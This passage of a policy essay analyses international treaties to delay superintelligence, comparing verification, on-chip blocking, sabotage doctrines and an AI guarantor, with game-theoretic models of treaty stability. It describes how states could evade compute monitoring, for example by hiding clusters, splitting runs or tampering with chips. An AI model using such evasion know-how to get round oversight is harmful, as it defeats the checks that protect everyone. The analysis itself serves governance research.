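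States would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into monitored facilities, and would update a register of the chips in them at least every 90 days. The register alone would be far too slow, because A could remove a thousand chips, finish a run and put them back before the next update. The draft therefore adds continuous monitoring, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If no method gives enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

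The technical body could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With current methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model. A facility with slow cables could keep serving lawful users, but A would have to rewire it before starting a prohibited training run. The rewiring would add to the breakout time and give inspectors a chance to notice.

If B suspects a violation, A must acknowledge B's complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, rather than the ten allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which this procedure is based. B can then ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Once the draft's Executive Council calls for one, A must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search departing vehicles.

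The weak point is the council, whose first members would be the United States and China. It can approve an inspection only by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is Baruch's problem again, and it is especially serious here because these are the two states most able to build what the treaty forbids.

The draft gives parties a way around the veto that can involve force. If there is "credible evidence" that a state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, any party may take what the draft calls protective actions, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. These should be a last resort, and sanctions and other peaceful measures should come first except in emergencies. Protective actions don't need the council's approval beforehand, but the council reviews each one afterwards.

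If the United States suspects a violation at a site in China, the draft lets China veto an inspection but not an airstrike. That makes it easier to get permission to destroy the site than to look inside it. Scher and colleagues presumably expect the threat of a strike to persuade China to allow the inspection, and it might. It would be safer if the mildest useful step were the easiest to authorise.

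Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this problem. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on superintelligence. The treaty's council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and approves inspections by majority vote. A council member suspected of a violation would have one vote, like every other member. For urgent changes to the treaty's technical limits, members would try to reach consensus for 24 hours and then vote.

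That procedure is clearly better for catching a violator, but the United States and China might never accept it. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the treaty suits their security interests, and those interests likely include a veto over inspections of their own military sites.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can hold one another back without a long negotiation. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If state A tried to gain a decisive lead through AI, state B would sabotage the project. B would have a reason to do this whether or not it expected A to succeed, because a superintelligence under A's control would threaten B's survival, and one that A lost control of would threaten everyone's.

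Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. B would begin by spying on A's developers. It might then have insiders tamper with the training data, or have hackers make the chips fail more often. After that, it could escalate to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary.

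They dismiss treaties that only pause AI development. They argue that armed forces want the same abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause, that without verification each side will suspect the other of carrying on in secret, and that without the threat of force some states will break their word. These are good objections to a voluntary pause, but the draft by Scher and colleagues includes both verification and the threat of force. Both proposals ultimately depend on B being able to wreck A's data centre.

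The draft treaty and the sabotage regime differ in what entitles B to act. Under the draft, B needs evidence that A has broken or is about to break the treaty, and the parties promise not to retaliate against a justified action. In the sabotage regime, B acts when it decides that A's project is destabilising, though A may disagree and has made no such promise.

B can decide on sabotage quickly because it doesn't need anyone else's approval. It would detect violations mainly by spying, though the threat of attack also gives it leverage to demand inspections. A could protect its project by building underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre. The excavation would also give B years of warning.

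Breakout time is more worrying, because it could shrink once AI systems can do AI research on their own. A state might then run 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times as fast, a 300-day project would take 30 days, while B's spies might still need two months to understand what they were looking at.

Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail for no obvious reason, so B could pass off an attack as an ordinary failure. But B can deter A only if A knows that B is ready to sabotage it, and they also say this readiness must be common knowledge. B could announce the policy and hide each attack, but A would then have grounds to blame B for every fault, including those B did not cause.

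To keep the standoff under control, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear how their responses would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They also suggest inspections and off-switches that several states control jointly. These precautions are sensible, but agreeing to all of them would require A and B to negotiate much of a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues also do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

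### Which delays an AI guarantor could shorten

An AI guarantor could speed up most of the steps in the 26-day example, but mainly at sites it already monitors. The estimates in this table are rough.

| Step | Time in the example | With an AI guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the run | 12 days | Minutes at a monitored site; possibly no faster at a hidden one |
| Hear A's explanation | 5 days | Hours, if A's chips keep trustworthy records |
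| Approve an inspection | 3 days | None, if the treaty approves it in advance |
| Enter and confirm | 3 days | Minutes with on-chip records; otherwise inspectors must still travel |
| Order a shutdown | 2 days | None, if the guarantor has standing authority |
| Stop the run | 1 day | Seconds with a working off-switch; otherwise it needs A's help or force |

For monitored chips, the gain could be very large. The guarantor could compare power use, network traffic and chip records at every declared facility at once, and notice on the first day that a job did not match A's description. It could ask A for specific records instead of a general explanation, and check them as they arrived.

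It could also remove one of A's better reasons for stalling. Even if A is innocent, it may not want foreign inspectors in a military data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was training a prohibited model. A human inspector could not do this as safely, because people remember what they see and may pass it on. A would still need to be sure that the AI inspector was not leaking anything, and B would need to be sure that A had not tampered with it.

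Speed helps less with the hidden cluster. A guarantor can analyse satellite images and sales records faster than people can, but if the images show only what looks like a hospital roof, faster analysis won't reveal more. The guarantor may still have to wait for an informant, and if it does find the cluster, it has no switch to shut it down.

The guarantor also cannot make slow responses fast. An embargo does not hurt A until A's reserves run out. Scher and colleagues mention faster options that states could install beforehand, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. They left these out of the draft's text, which includes only milder deterrents.

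The two steps that take no time in the table depend more on politics than on intelligence. The guarantor can skip the council's vote only if A and B have given it that power in the treaty. This is Baruch's demand in another form, and states may dislike it for the same reasons. They might accept it more readily if the first step were mild. The draft already lets the head of its technical body tighten the training limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

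A and B could apply the same idea to suspected runs. The guarantor might be allowed to pause a run immediately for up to three days. If the suspicion proved wrong, A would have lost 72,000 chip-hours on its thousand chips, and the other parties could compensate it for them. But if the pause ended automatically, A could refuse to cooperate until it ran out, and if only a unanimous council could extend it, A could veto the extension. It would be better for the pause to end when inspectors had examined the site and found nothing. If A were innocent, it could then get its chips back quickly by letting the inspectors in.

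### Is force on suspicion still a remedy?

Force can remedy a breach only if one has occurred, and the guarantor may be unsure whether it has. For example, it may have strong but incomplete evidence that A is already training past the cap. Destroying the chips would be a remedy if A is in fact doing so, because it would end a continuing breach, but otherwise the guarantor would have attacked a state that kept its promise.

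If the guarantor instead believes that A is about to start, using force would block a breach, even if the guarantor calls it enforcement. The draft by Scher and colleagues permits protective actions against a state that has begun prohibited work or "imminently intends" to begin it. In practice A would usually be in breach already, because its secret cluster would break the rule on chips.

That makes the action a remedy, though perhaps for something minor. Under the draft, any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so B does not have to prove that A's run was dangerous or that A meant any harm. This saves a great deal of time, for the same reason that the 1946 consultants wanted to ban operations rather than motives. But a run 1 percent over the cap could lead to an airstrike. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at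 which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, so at first many violations would be harmless.

The draft requires protective actions to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a data centre for slightly exceeding a limit. But the acting state is the first to judge whether its action meets these requirements, and the council judges only later. The United States and China both sit on the council, and each can block a finding against itself.

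Scher and colleagues justify the use of force under the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, and argue that a threat as large and fast as superintelligence may require states to act first. The argument is fairly strong if A is days away from a system that could kill everyone, but weak if A has only trained a slightly larger model than the treaty allows. The usual law of countermeasures would not help B in either case, because it excludes force. The precedents in the draft, such as the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, show that states sometimes use force when they are frightened enough, but they don't settle whether it is legal.

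A guarantor could avoid much of the difficulty by matching the response to the evidence. Moderate suspicion would justify a pause, which the guarantor can undo. Destroying the hardware would require confirmation, unless A refused to allow an inspection and the run was close to finishing. But a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips can finish the whole run in less than three days. The guarantor might then have to choose between using force on weak evidence and not responding at all.

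The draft also permits protective actions against states that never joined the treaty. C has made no promise about training runs, so it cannot breach the treaty, and an attack on its data centres cannot be a remedy for a breach. Such an attack might still be justified as self-defence if the danger were great enough, but the guarantor would be holding C to terms that only A and B had accepted.

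## Which kind of agreement is less likely to collapse

The treaty will last only while A and B prefer it to a race, however fast a guarantor responds. Aarne and Petrie's simple model of that preference helps explain why they usually expect a verification-based agreement to be more stable than a ruleset-based one, even though blocking breaches sounds more durable.

### When breaking the treaty pays

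The model has two equally strong states, and each can keep the treaty or secretly break it. If one discovers that the other has broken it, it abandons the treaty too, and both race to build the most powerful AI. The model has four quantities:

- U(C) is the value to each state of a treaty that both keep. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. If it is 1.5, a state values winning half as much again as the treaty.
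- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to break the treaty wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to both states, and so is losing the race. A can therefore expect a breach to be worth

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D).

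The treaty is stable if this is less than 1, because A then does better by keeping it. The same holds for B.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, so U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. The treaty is therefore stable if P(W|D), A's chance of winning if it breaches, is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. With an even chance of winning, a breach would be worth only 0.675 to A.

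The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value winning at 2 to 10, while one content with its present position would value it near 1. The 10 percent risk draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie reason that the risk would be higher in a race with no coordination.

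If the risk is high enough, the treaty is stable even if the first violator is certain to win. Setting P(W|D) to 1 gives

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1,

and therefore

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

Aarne and Petrie print this condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W), which does not follow from their own inequality. The two versions agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent and the printed one is 67 percent, so the error makes the treaty look less secure than it is. When U(W) is above 2, the error is more dangerous because it makes the treaty look more secure than it is. If U(W) is 4, for example, the treaty would count as secure at any risk above 25 percent under the printed condition, but the correct threshold is 75 percent. The mistake does not affect the 0.74 in their example.

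| U(W) | Highest safe P(W\|D) if P(doom) is 0.1 | Highest safe P(W\|D) if P(doom) is 0.3 | P(doom) above which the treaty is always stable | Printed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | Any | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the last row, no guarantor could save the treaty by detecting breaches faster. Even instant detection can reduce the violator's chance of winning only to about one half, and with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, an even race would still be worth 4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.8.

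The same calculation applies to joining. If A is far enough ahead to have an 80 percent chance of winning, the race is worth 1.08 to A and only 0.27 to B. A would refuse an equal treaty, but B could concede a lot and still do better than it would by racing. If B gave up 0.1 and A gained as much, A would get 1.1 from the treaty and B would still have 0.9.

### One-sided failure

Under a verification-based agreement, neither side's chips are locked. A can break the treaty at any time, but B can start its own run as soon as it learns of A's. This keeps P(W|D) fairly close to one half. If a short head start raised it to 0.55, a breach would be worth 0.74 to A, well below the value of the treaty.

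Under a ruleset-based agreement, A has to defeat the block before it can race. Suppose its engineers secretly find a software flaw that unlocks a million chips at once. A can now race while B's chips are still locked. If changing the rules requires both parties' signatures, A can keep them locked by withholding its own. B would have to find a flaw itself or manufacture new chips, and either could take far longer than starting a training run.

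Aarne and Petrie think that the possibility of such a one-sided failure might stop important states from signing. The danger is smaller if A has to tamper with each chip by hand, because A's advantage would then grow slowly and B might notice in time. But Aarne and Petrie cannot rule out a flaw that works on very large numbers of chips.

A and B could give the guarantor an emergency key to unlock B's chips once the guarantor confirms that A has escaped the rules. That would reduce A's advantage, but the key would be worth stealing. With the key in place, the blocking treaty could also collapse as suddenly as one based on verification.

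### The race after a collapse

The main weakness of verification is that if the treaty fails, both sides can immediately use all their chips for whatever it prohibited. A block that still works would slow the race down, since a state that wanted to leave would have to make unrestricted chips first.

Aarne and Petrie point out that a more dangerous collapse may make the treaty more stable, because both sides have more to fear from it. If unrestricted chips raised P(doom) from 0.1 to 0.3, A would need a 95 percent chance of winning for a breach to be worthwhile. But a more stable treaty is not necessarily safer. If a treaty has a 10 percent chance of collapsing into a race with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, the overall risk is 3 percent. If it has a 20 percent chance of collapsing, but into a race with a 10 percent risk, the overall risk is 2 percent.

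The race could also become more dangerous during the treaty. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They would keep building chips in the meantime, partly so that developers could afford safer but less efficient methods. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how fast AI research could become if the agreement failed. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase would make AI-driven research about five times as fast. Progress that would once have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and about 15 hours in 2040.

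This matters because Aarne and Petrie, who otherwise prefer verification, think blocking would be more stable if a violator could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive lead before anyone responded. With monitoring in nearly real time, the violator would have to do this within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find particularly plausible in April 2025. Forethought's estimate suggests that it could become plausible late in a long pause if states keep adding chips. A's chance of winning would then approach certainty, and a breach would be worth up to 1.35 in the original example.

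The response time could also shrink more gradually. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, with computing power doubling every six months. If the follower broke the pause on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the leader's visible lead would be unchanged.

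As the time needed to catch up shrinks, the parties must spend more on monitoring to deter a breach, until monitoring costs more than the treaty is worth to them. In Gan's main example this happens after 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of a pause, so at the original monitoring cost the pause could not begin. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. But an AI guarantor that made monitoring much cheaper could plausibly make a treaty last much longer.

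Plan A responds to the growing danger by making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular messages from the other country to keep running. If the deal broke down, both sides would lose the chips built under it. The precaution seems sensible, since *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence by one of the plan's designers, cites a colleague's estimate that such a slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. At a constant rate, that is nearly 7 percent a year.

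Forethought doubts that either government would go through with destroying the data centres. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its data centres and race. Destroying them would cause immediate and enormous economic damage, and the United States might already have copied its new model elsewhere. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation.

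That would be an AI guarantor that only remedies breaches, and it would be valuable because it removes the option of doing nothing. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* makes the general point that outsiders can trust a simple automatic mechanism more easily than a sophisticated agent's promise. Its example is a Soviet nuclear control system that sensors alone could trigger. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a false alarm in Plan A's system could destroy much of two economies.

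### A penalty for trying to beat the block

Blocking does not remove the need for sanctions either. The following illustration extends Aarne and Petrie's model with invented numbers. Suppose that defeating the block gives A a 0.85 chance of winning the race. Success is then worth

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.85 = 1.1475.

Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt costs A nothing, A still has the treaty, worth 1. Trying is therefore worth

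1.1475q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 0.1475q,

which is more than 1 however small q is. A would have a reason to try even at odds of a thousand to one, and to try again after each failure.

Now suppose that a failed attempt brings sanctions that leave A with 0.8. Trying pays only if

1.1475q + 0.8 × (1 − q) > 1,

or q > 0.2/0.3475, which is about 58 percent.

The guarantor also has to notice failed attempts. If it catches only half of them, a failed attempt leaves A with 0.9 on average, and A does better by trying when its chance of success is above 40 percent.

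A strong block greatly reduces the penalty needed to deter A. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, A can be deterred by the certainty that failure will bring a penalty of 0.017, which is less than 2 percent of what the treaty is worth. The guarantor would also impose this penalty on a state that had failed to break out, rather than on one that might already have won. Blocking and punishment therefore work better together than this choice between two kinds of treaty suggests.

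A treaty that punishes attempts has to define them. A's engineers may study the chips for flaws to exploit them, or to make sure that B cannot. A and B could permit this research but require each side to report any flaw it finds to the guarantor within a few days. Hiding a flaw would then be a breach, even if the side that found it never used it.

### What the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than die in a catastrophe, although their model gives both outcomes a value of 0. If losing to rivals were worth 0.4, the chance of winning above which a breach is worthwhile in their example would fall from 74 to 65 percent, because the state would have less to fear from failure.

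*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which each of two states chooses once between pausing and racing. A race won by a state that cuts corners has a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys, and the catastrophe can be much worse than losing. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable when a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

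But unless the catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad, a mutual race is stable too. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state wants to do whatever the other does, whether that is pausing or racing. A guarantor that only verifies could help most in this range, by convincing each side that the other has stopped. Below 1.6, reassurance is useless in the model, because each state would race even if it knew that the other had paused.

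Some estimates of the payoffs are more optimistic. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns 5 to each state when neither races, and only 3 to a state that races alone, because racing endangers the winner as well. If governments agreed, a treaty would hardly need enforcing. But leaders who think they can control the technology will assign a higher payoff to racing alone.

Aarne and Petrie's model also assumes that B will always respond to a breach by racing. B has nothing to lose by doing so, since losing the race is already as bad for it as a catastrophe. Gan instead asks whether B would want to restart the race. In one version, a race from the beginning of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, so the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than join in. Its threat to race is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. The threat becomes credible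 only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

A higher P(doom) makes A less eager to break the treaty, but it also makes B less willing to punish A for a breach, so it does not always make the treaty more stable. A guarantor could avoid this problem with a response that is safer than a race, such as shutting down A's chips.

Gan's results also show that a stable treaty may provide little protection. In the main example, a 32 percent chance of catching a violator in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. That failure rate would be tolerable for a trade treaty, but hardly for one meant to prevent extinction.

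Finally, the model implies that at a high enough P(doom) even a state certain to win would keep the treaty. Aarne and Petrie concede this is unrealistic, because a state with a huge lead could slow down and make its project safer. The corrected condition above is therefore a rough guide, and a treaty that relied on it alone would be less stable than it appeared.

### Binding a state that is already ahead

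A treaty can also collapse without a breach. Suppose A gains a large lead in AI through work that the treaty allows. B may fear that A will use the lead to dominate it, and may attack while it still can. If B would lose 10 from domination and 4 from a war, it has a reason to attack once it thinks the chance of domination is above 40 percent.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could reassure its rivals in this position. They call the strategy restraint, meaning that the leading state gives up the option of threatening other countries' survival even if AI would make it easy. In the example, lowering B's estimate from 50 to 30 percent would be enough to prevent the war, so A would not have to make domination impossible.

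Some of their options bind the leading state in advance, while others leave it free to act and make it pay.

| Option | How it would hold A back |
|---|---|
| Limits on AI models or chips | In advance: A's systems lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them |
| Active shields | In advance: A's weapons work only after an attack, or only in a set area |
| Public promises and stronger oversight by Congress | Consequences: breaking the promise damages A's reputation and its leaders' standing at home |
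| Escrow | Consequences: a third party keeps or destroys assets that A has handed over |
| Automatic degradation | Consequences: a first strike by A disables its own data centres or weapons |

In Patell and Guest's formal model, a promise restrains an aggressive state only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what the state would gain from dominance. If the state values victory at 1.5 and peace at 1, the penalty must be at least 0.5, or half the value of peace. Spending money to signal good intentions does not work, because an aggressive state would spend it too, wait for its lead, and then attack.

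Penalties also deter A less as its lead grows. A state that dominates the world may care little about its reputation, and a sum that seems huge today could be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. A might even seize back its deposit. Patell and Guest instead suggest putting AI chips in escrow in a country that A does not control. A could use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise, and the host could destroy them if A broke it. Plan A's data centres in Mongolia would work in much the same way.

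Automatic degradation has a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. An AI guarantor could likewise penalise a confirmed breach unless the parties agreed to stop the penalty, which would partly solve Baruch's problem.

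Binding A in advance avoids having to punish a state that may be too strong to punish, but it is technically harder. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. B would need proof that A had no hidden systems without the limits, and that the limited systems would not help to build unlimited successors. Even harmless-looking research could produce a new weapon. An active shield would also have to recognise an attack while A tried to fake one and B tried to hide one. It would be easier for a weapon to check only its location, so a promise not to operate beyond a certain line may be more practical than a promise never to strike first.

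Patell and Guest consider escrow, active shields and automatic degradation speculative, and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. The best time for A to accept such limits is probably before it knows whether it will win, when it has its own reasons to want B restrained and B can still offer it something in return.

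## How much the guarantor must see and control

Under any limit that A and B accept, the guarantor will see some of what they do, and someone will have the power to act on that information. A common objection to blocking is that it needs more intrusive monitoring than a remedy does. Bostrom's preventive policing certainly would need more, because the police cannot stop an unknown bomber without watching everyone. Whether blocking a treaty breach also needs more depends on what the system must observe, who receives the information, and who can act on it.

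Consider the training cap. Chips that block forbidden work must check every job, whereas a guarantor that responds afterwards can check a sample. Suppose A disguises a forbidden run as 1,000 small jobs, and the guarantor examines 1 percent of all jobs at random. If any one piece would give the run away, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰,

or more than 99.99 percent. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, likewise conclude that random testing of small jobs would be enough to catch a major attempt at evasion.

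Blocking therefore requires a hundred times as much observation as sampling in this example, but a chip can do the observing itself without reporting to anyone. With sampling, the guarantor sees the sampled jobs, and if one looks suspicious, other states will want to see the evidence before they punish A. Aarne and Petrie point out that punishment also usually requires knowing who controls which chips, whereas a chip can block forbidden work regardless of who owns it.

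The objection is much stronger when an action's purpose determines whether it is a breach, because waiting for the breach is then far less intrusive than preventing it. If A and B have agreed not to attack each other's computer networks, B can find a break-in on its own systems without looking inside A's. To prevent the break-in, the guarantor would have to know why A's engineers were searching for security flaws, which could mean reading their messages and plans.

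### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

Evidence that reassures B about A's compliance can also help B attack A. An inspector who visits a military base to count nuclear weapons may learn what else the base can do and where it is vulnerable. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

Fear of exposing secrets has obstructed arms control before. Saddam Hussein kept hindering United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would learn about the security apparatus that protected his regime, and that foreign powers would use the information against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal system of verification, partly because inspectors would have had to collect trade secrets from civilian biotechnology firms. A state that turns inspectors away may, like Iraq, be hiding something other than a breach, so a guarantor that relies on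 remedies would have weak grounds for punishing a state for refusal alone.

The trade-off is more severe when the information is more sensitive, when more of it is unrelated to the treaty, and when B's spies know less of it already. An inspection would do A no harm if it revealed only whether A was complying, or only what B had already learned from satellites and informants.

A register of every chip site would make A's declarations easy to check, but it would also show an attacker where to strike. The danger is greatest under the treaties and sabotage schemes that respond to a breach with missile strikes. Harack and colleagues describe a partial solution, in which monitoring equipment travels with the hardware and reports on it closely while its exact location stays secret. This works better for chips that stop themselves than for a guarantor that must send someone to cut the power, because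 that person would need to know where the chips are.

A can also show inspectors the data centres it declares, but proving that it has no others is much harder. Verifiers partly get around this by having A declare what it owns, looking for inconsistencies, and accounting for something A has only a limited supply of. Suppose sales records show that A bought a million H100s and inspectors find 99 percent of them. The missing 10,000 could reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, but would need eight years to reach 10²⁷. So the audit is almost useless for verifying the lower cap but quite reassuring for the higher one, provided that A has no secret chip factory.

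States have never required certainty that every breach of a treaty would be detected. George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, said of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that perfect verification did not exist, but that the treaty's layers of checks were sufficient. The great powers accepted a ban on biological weapons without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They would presumably demand much stronger verification for a treaty on superintelligence.

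### What states could verify, and how soon

Harack and colleagues judge several kinds of AI agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable now | After five years' effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international project | Yes | Yes |
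| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The training cap belongs in the fourth row. The forecast for it is more robust than it may look, because Harack and colleagues assume that developers can split training between data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that treaties will cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies.

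One method lets party B test party A's work without seeing it. While A's data centre runs, hardware there produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from A's code, data and models. A commitment reveals nothing about the material, but if A later substitutes different material, the two won't match. A then sends the real material, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that A and B built and guard together. Computers there check the material against the commitments and run B's tests, which B can keep secret from A, and only the results leave the building.

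Engineers could produce the commitments with the confidential computing features that some leading AI chips already have, which process private data in a protected area and release only the result. Or they could attach separate devices to the network equipment to make commitments about all the traffic. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and install. New features inside the chip would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's hardware, and they would be hard to trust because nobody can check the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

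Work on the full system would have to start at least a year, and perhaps several years, before states could rely on it. Harack and colleagues say that the network version leaves many open questions about difficulty, cost and time, and that it may also weaken states' security and slow their computers. The uncertainty about cost matters because, in Gan's model of a pause, the cost of monitoring determined how long the pause could last, and halving that cost lengthened the pause by more than a year.

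The system's security is also uncertain. The first item on Harack and colleagues' list of research needs is how well confidential computing withstands extremely sophisticated attacks, which A and B could both carry out. An AI guarantor in the neutral data centre could judge cases that a fixed test would miss, but it would also hold both states' most valuable secrets in one place.

### Whether chips that enforce rules need fewer inspectors

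Aarne and Petrie suggest that most of the world's AI computing could go largely untracked and uninspected once chips reliably enforced a treaty's rules. The chips would have to be perfectly tamper-proof and block every violation, so that none needed punishing, and chips without the enforcement feature would have to pose no danger. Aarne and Petrie think it very unlikely that all these conditions would hold when states first came to depend on the system.

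Until then, they would keep a register of controlled chips, older AI chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines inside those factories. Inspectors would visit a random selection. Each controlled chip might record when it was switched off, and its owner would have to explain those periods, because the owner could have tampered with the chip during them. Powerful gaming chips could probably stay outside the system, since a state that bought enough of them for a large cluster would attract attention.

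The factories would need close supervision as well. Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing. If A had sabotaged n devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance that sampling detects the sabotage is about 10 percent if A has sabotaged 100 devices, 63 percent for 1,000, and nearly 100 percent for 10,000. A needs only 1,000 for its 29-day run, so it would have a fair chance of escaping detection if inspectors relied on sampling alone. They would therefore also distribute the devices to buyers at random, so that A could not count on receiving the ones it had sabotaged.

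This inspection is extensive, but it covers hardware, and someone who checks that a seal is intact learns much less about A's research than someone who reads A's training code. To that extent, the case for enforcement inside the chip is sound.

It fails for chips that nobody has registered. To find them, Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to examine satellite images, penetrate foreign armed forces, and watch AI researchers for changes in behaviour that might indicate a secret project. A guarantor that relies on remedies needs the same search if the breach is secret and dangerous, because it cannot respond to a run it never finds. This search is probably the most intrusive part of either system.

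Remedies need far less surveillance when the victim can see the breach. If A stops supplying computing time to B's scientists, B will notice and complain, so nobody has to search A's territory. The guarantor can also wait for evidence. A might agree to open its records after a year, when they would reveal little of current value, and the delay would not weaken a claim for compensation. But records opened after a year would come too late to prevent a 29-day training run.

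### The power to report and the power to disable

A guarantor that only verifies can report that A broke the treaty, while one that blocks can also stop A's computers, including those doing lawful work. Aarne and Petrie note that verification gives governments no new direct means of restricting anyone, because a chip's owner knows what they are being asked to prove and can refuse. Fixed rules in the chips do restrict people, but the discretion to refuse a particular user a licence is more dangerous.

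If a report automatically triggered sanctions, however, a false one could do A as much damage as a false shutdown. Governments can guard against this by reviewing the evidence before they act, but that takes time and allows them to ignore a true report.

Sharing the keys is the obvious protection against a false shutdown. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence signed by any one of several major states could keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused. This protects small countries fairly well. But if A is one of those states, it can sign for its own chips, and the switch will never work against it.

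With two states and a guarantor, there are three simple arrangements. The table assumes that A always signs for its own chips.

| Signatures needed to keep A's chips running | Who can stop them | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of A, B and the guarantor | Nobody but A | A can ignore the treaty |
| Any two | B and the guarantor together | They may collude against A |
| All three | B alone or the guarantor alone | Either can blackmail A |

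The second option is the most attractive because B could not shut A down out of hostility, and the guarantor could not do so on its own initiative. But the guarantor would have the deciding vote whenever A and B disagreed, so the two states would still be trusting it with a great deal.

Voting among a larger group would dilute that power, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority might write rules that slowed a chip or model used mainly by one country. They expect each major state to insist on enough votes to veto changes to the rules.

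A and B could also limit the effects of the worst abuse by agreeing on a baseline ruleset. Small clusters could always run whatever their owners liked, and models once approved as safe would stay approved. A's hospitals might then keep working during a dispute about A's research. Aarne and Petrie compare such a ruleset to a bill of rights, but consider it very difficult to build into early versions.

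Another safeguard is to separate the guarantor's functions. One body could hold the records, another decide whether they showed a breach, and a third keep the signing keys. Abusing this power would then require all three bodies, but so would a legitimate shutdown, and each handover would take time the guarantor may not have. The same principle can apply to manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could build the sealed cases for each other's chips, since each would want a case the other could not open. The blocs would not make the processors inside for each other, because a hidden flaw might let the maker turn off the other side's computers.

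### What chip makers and governments say about remote disabling

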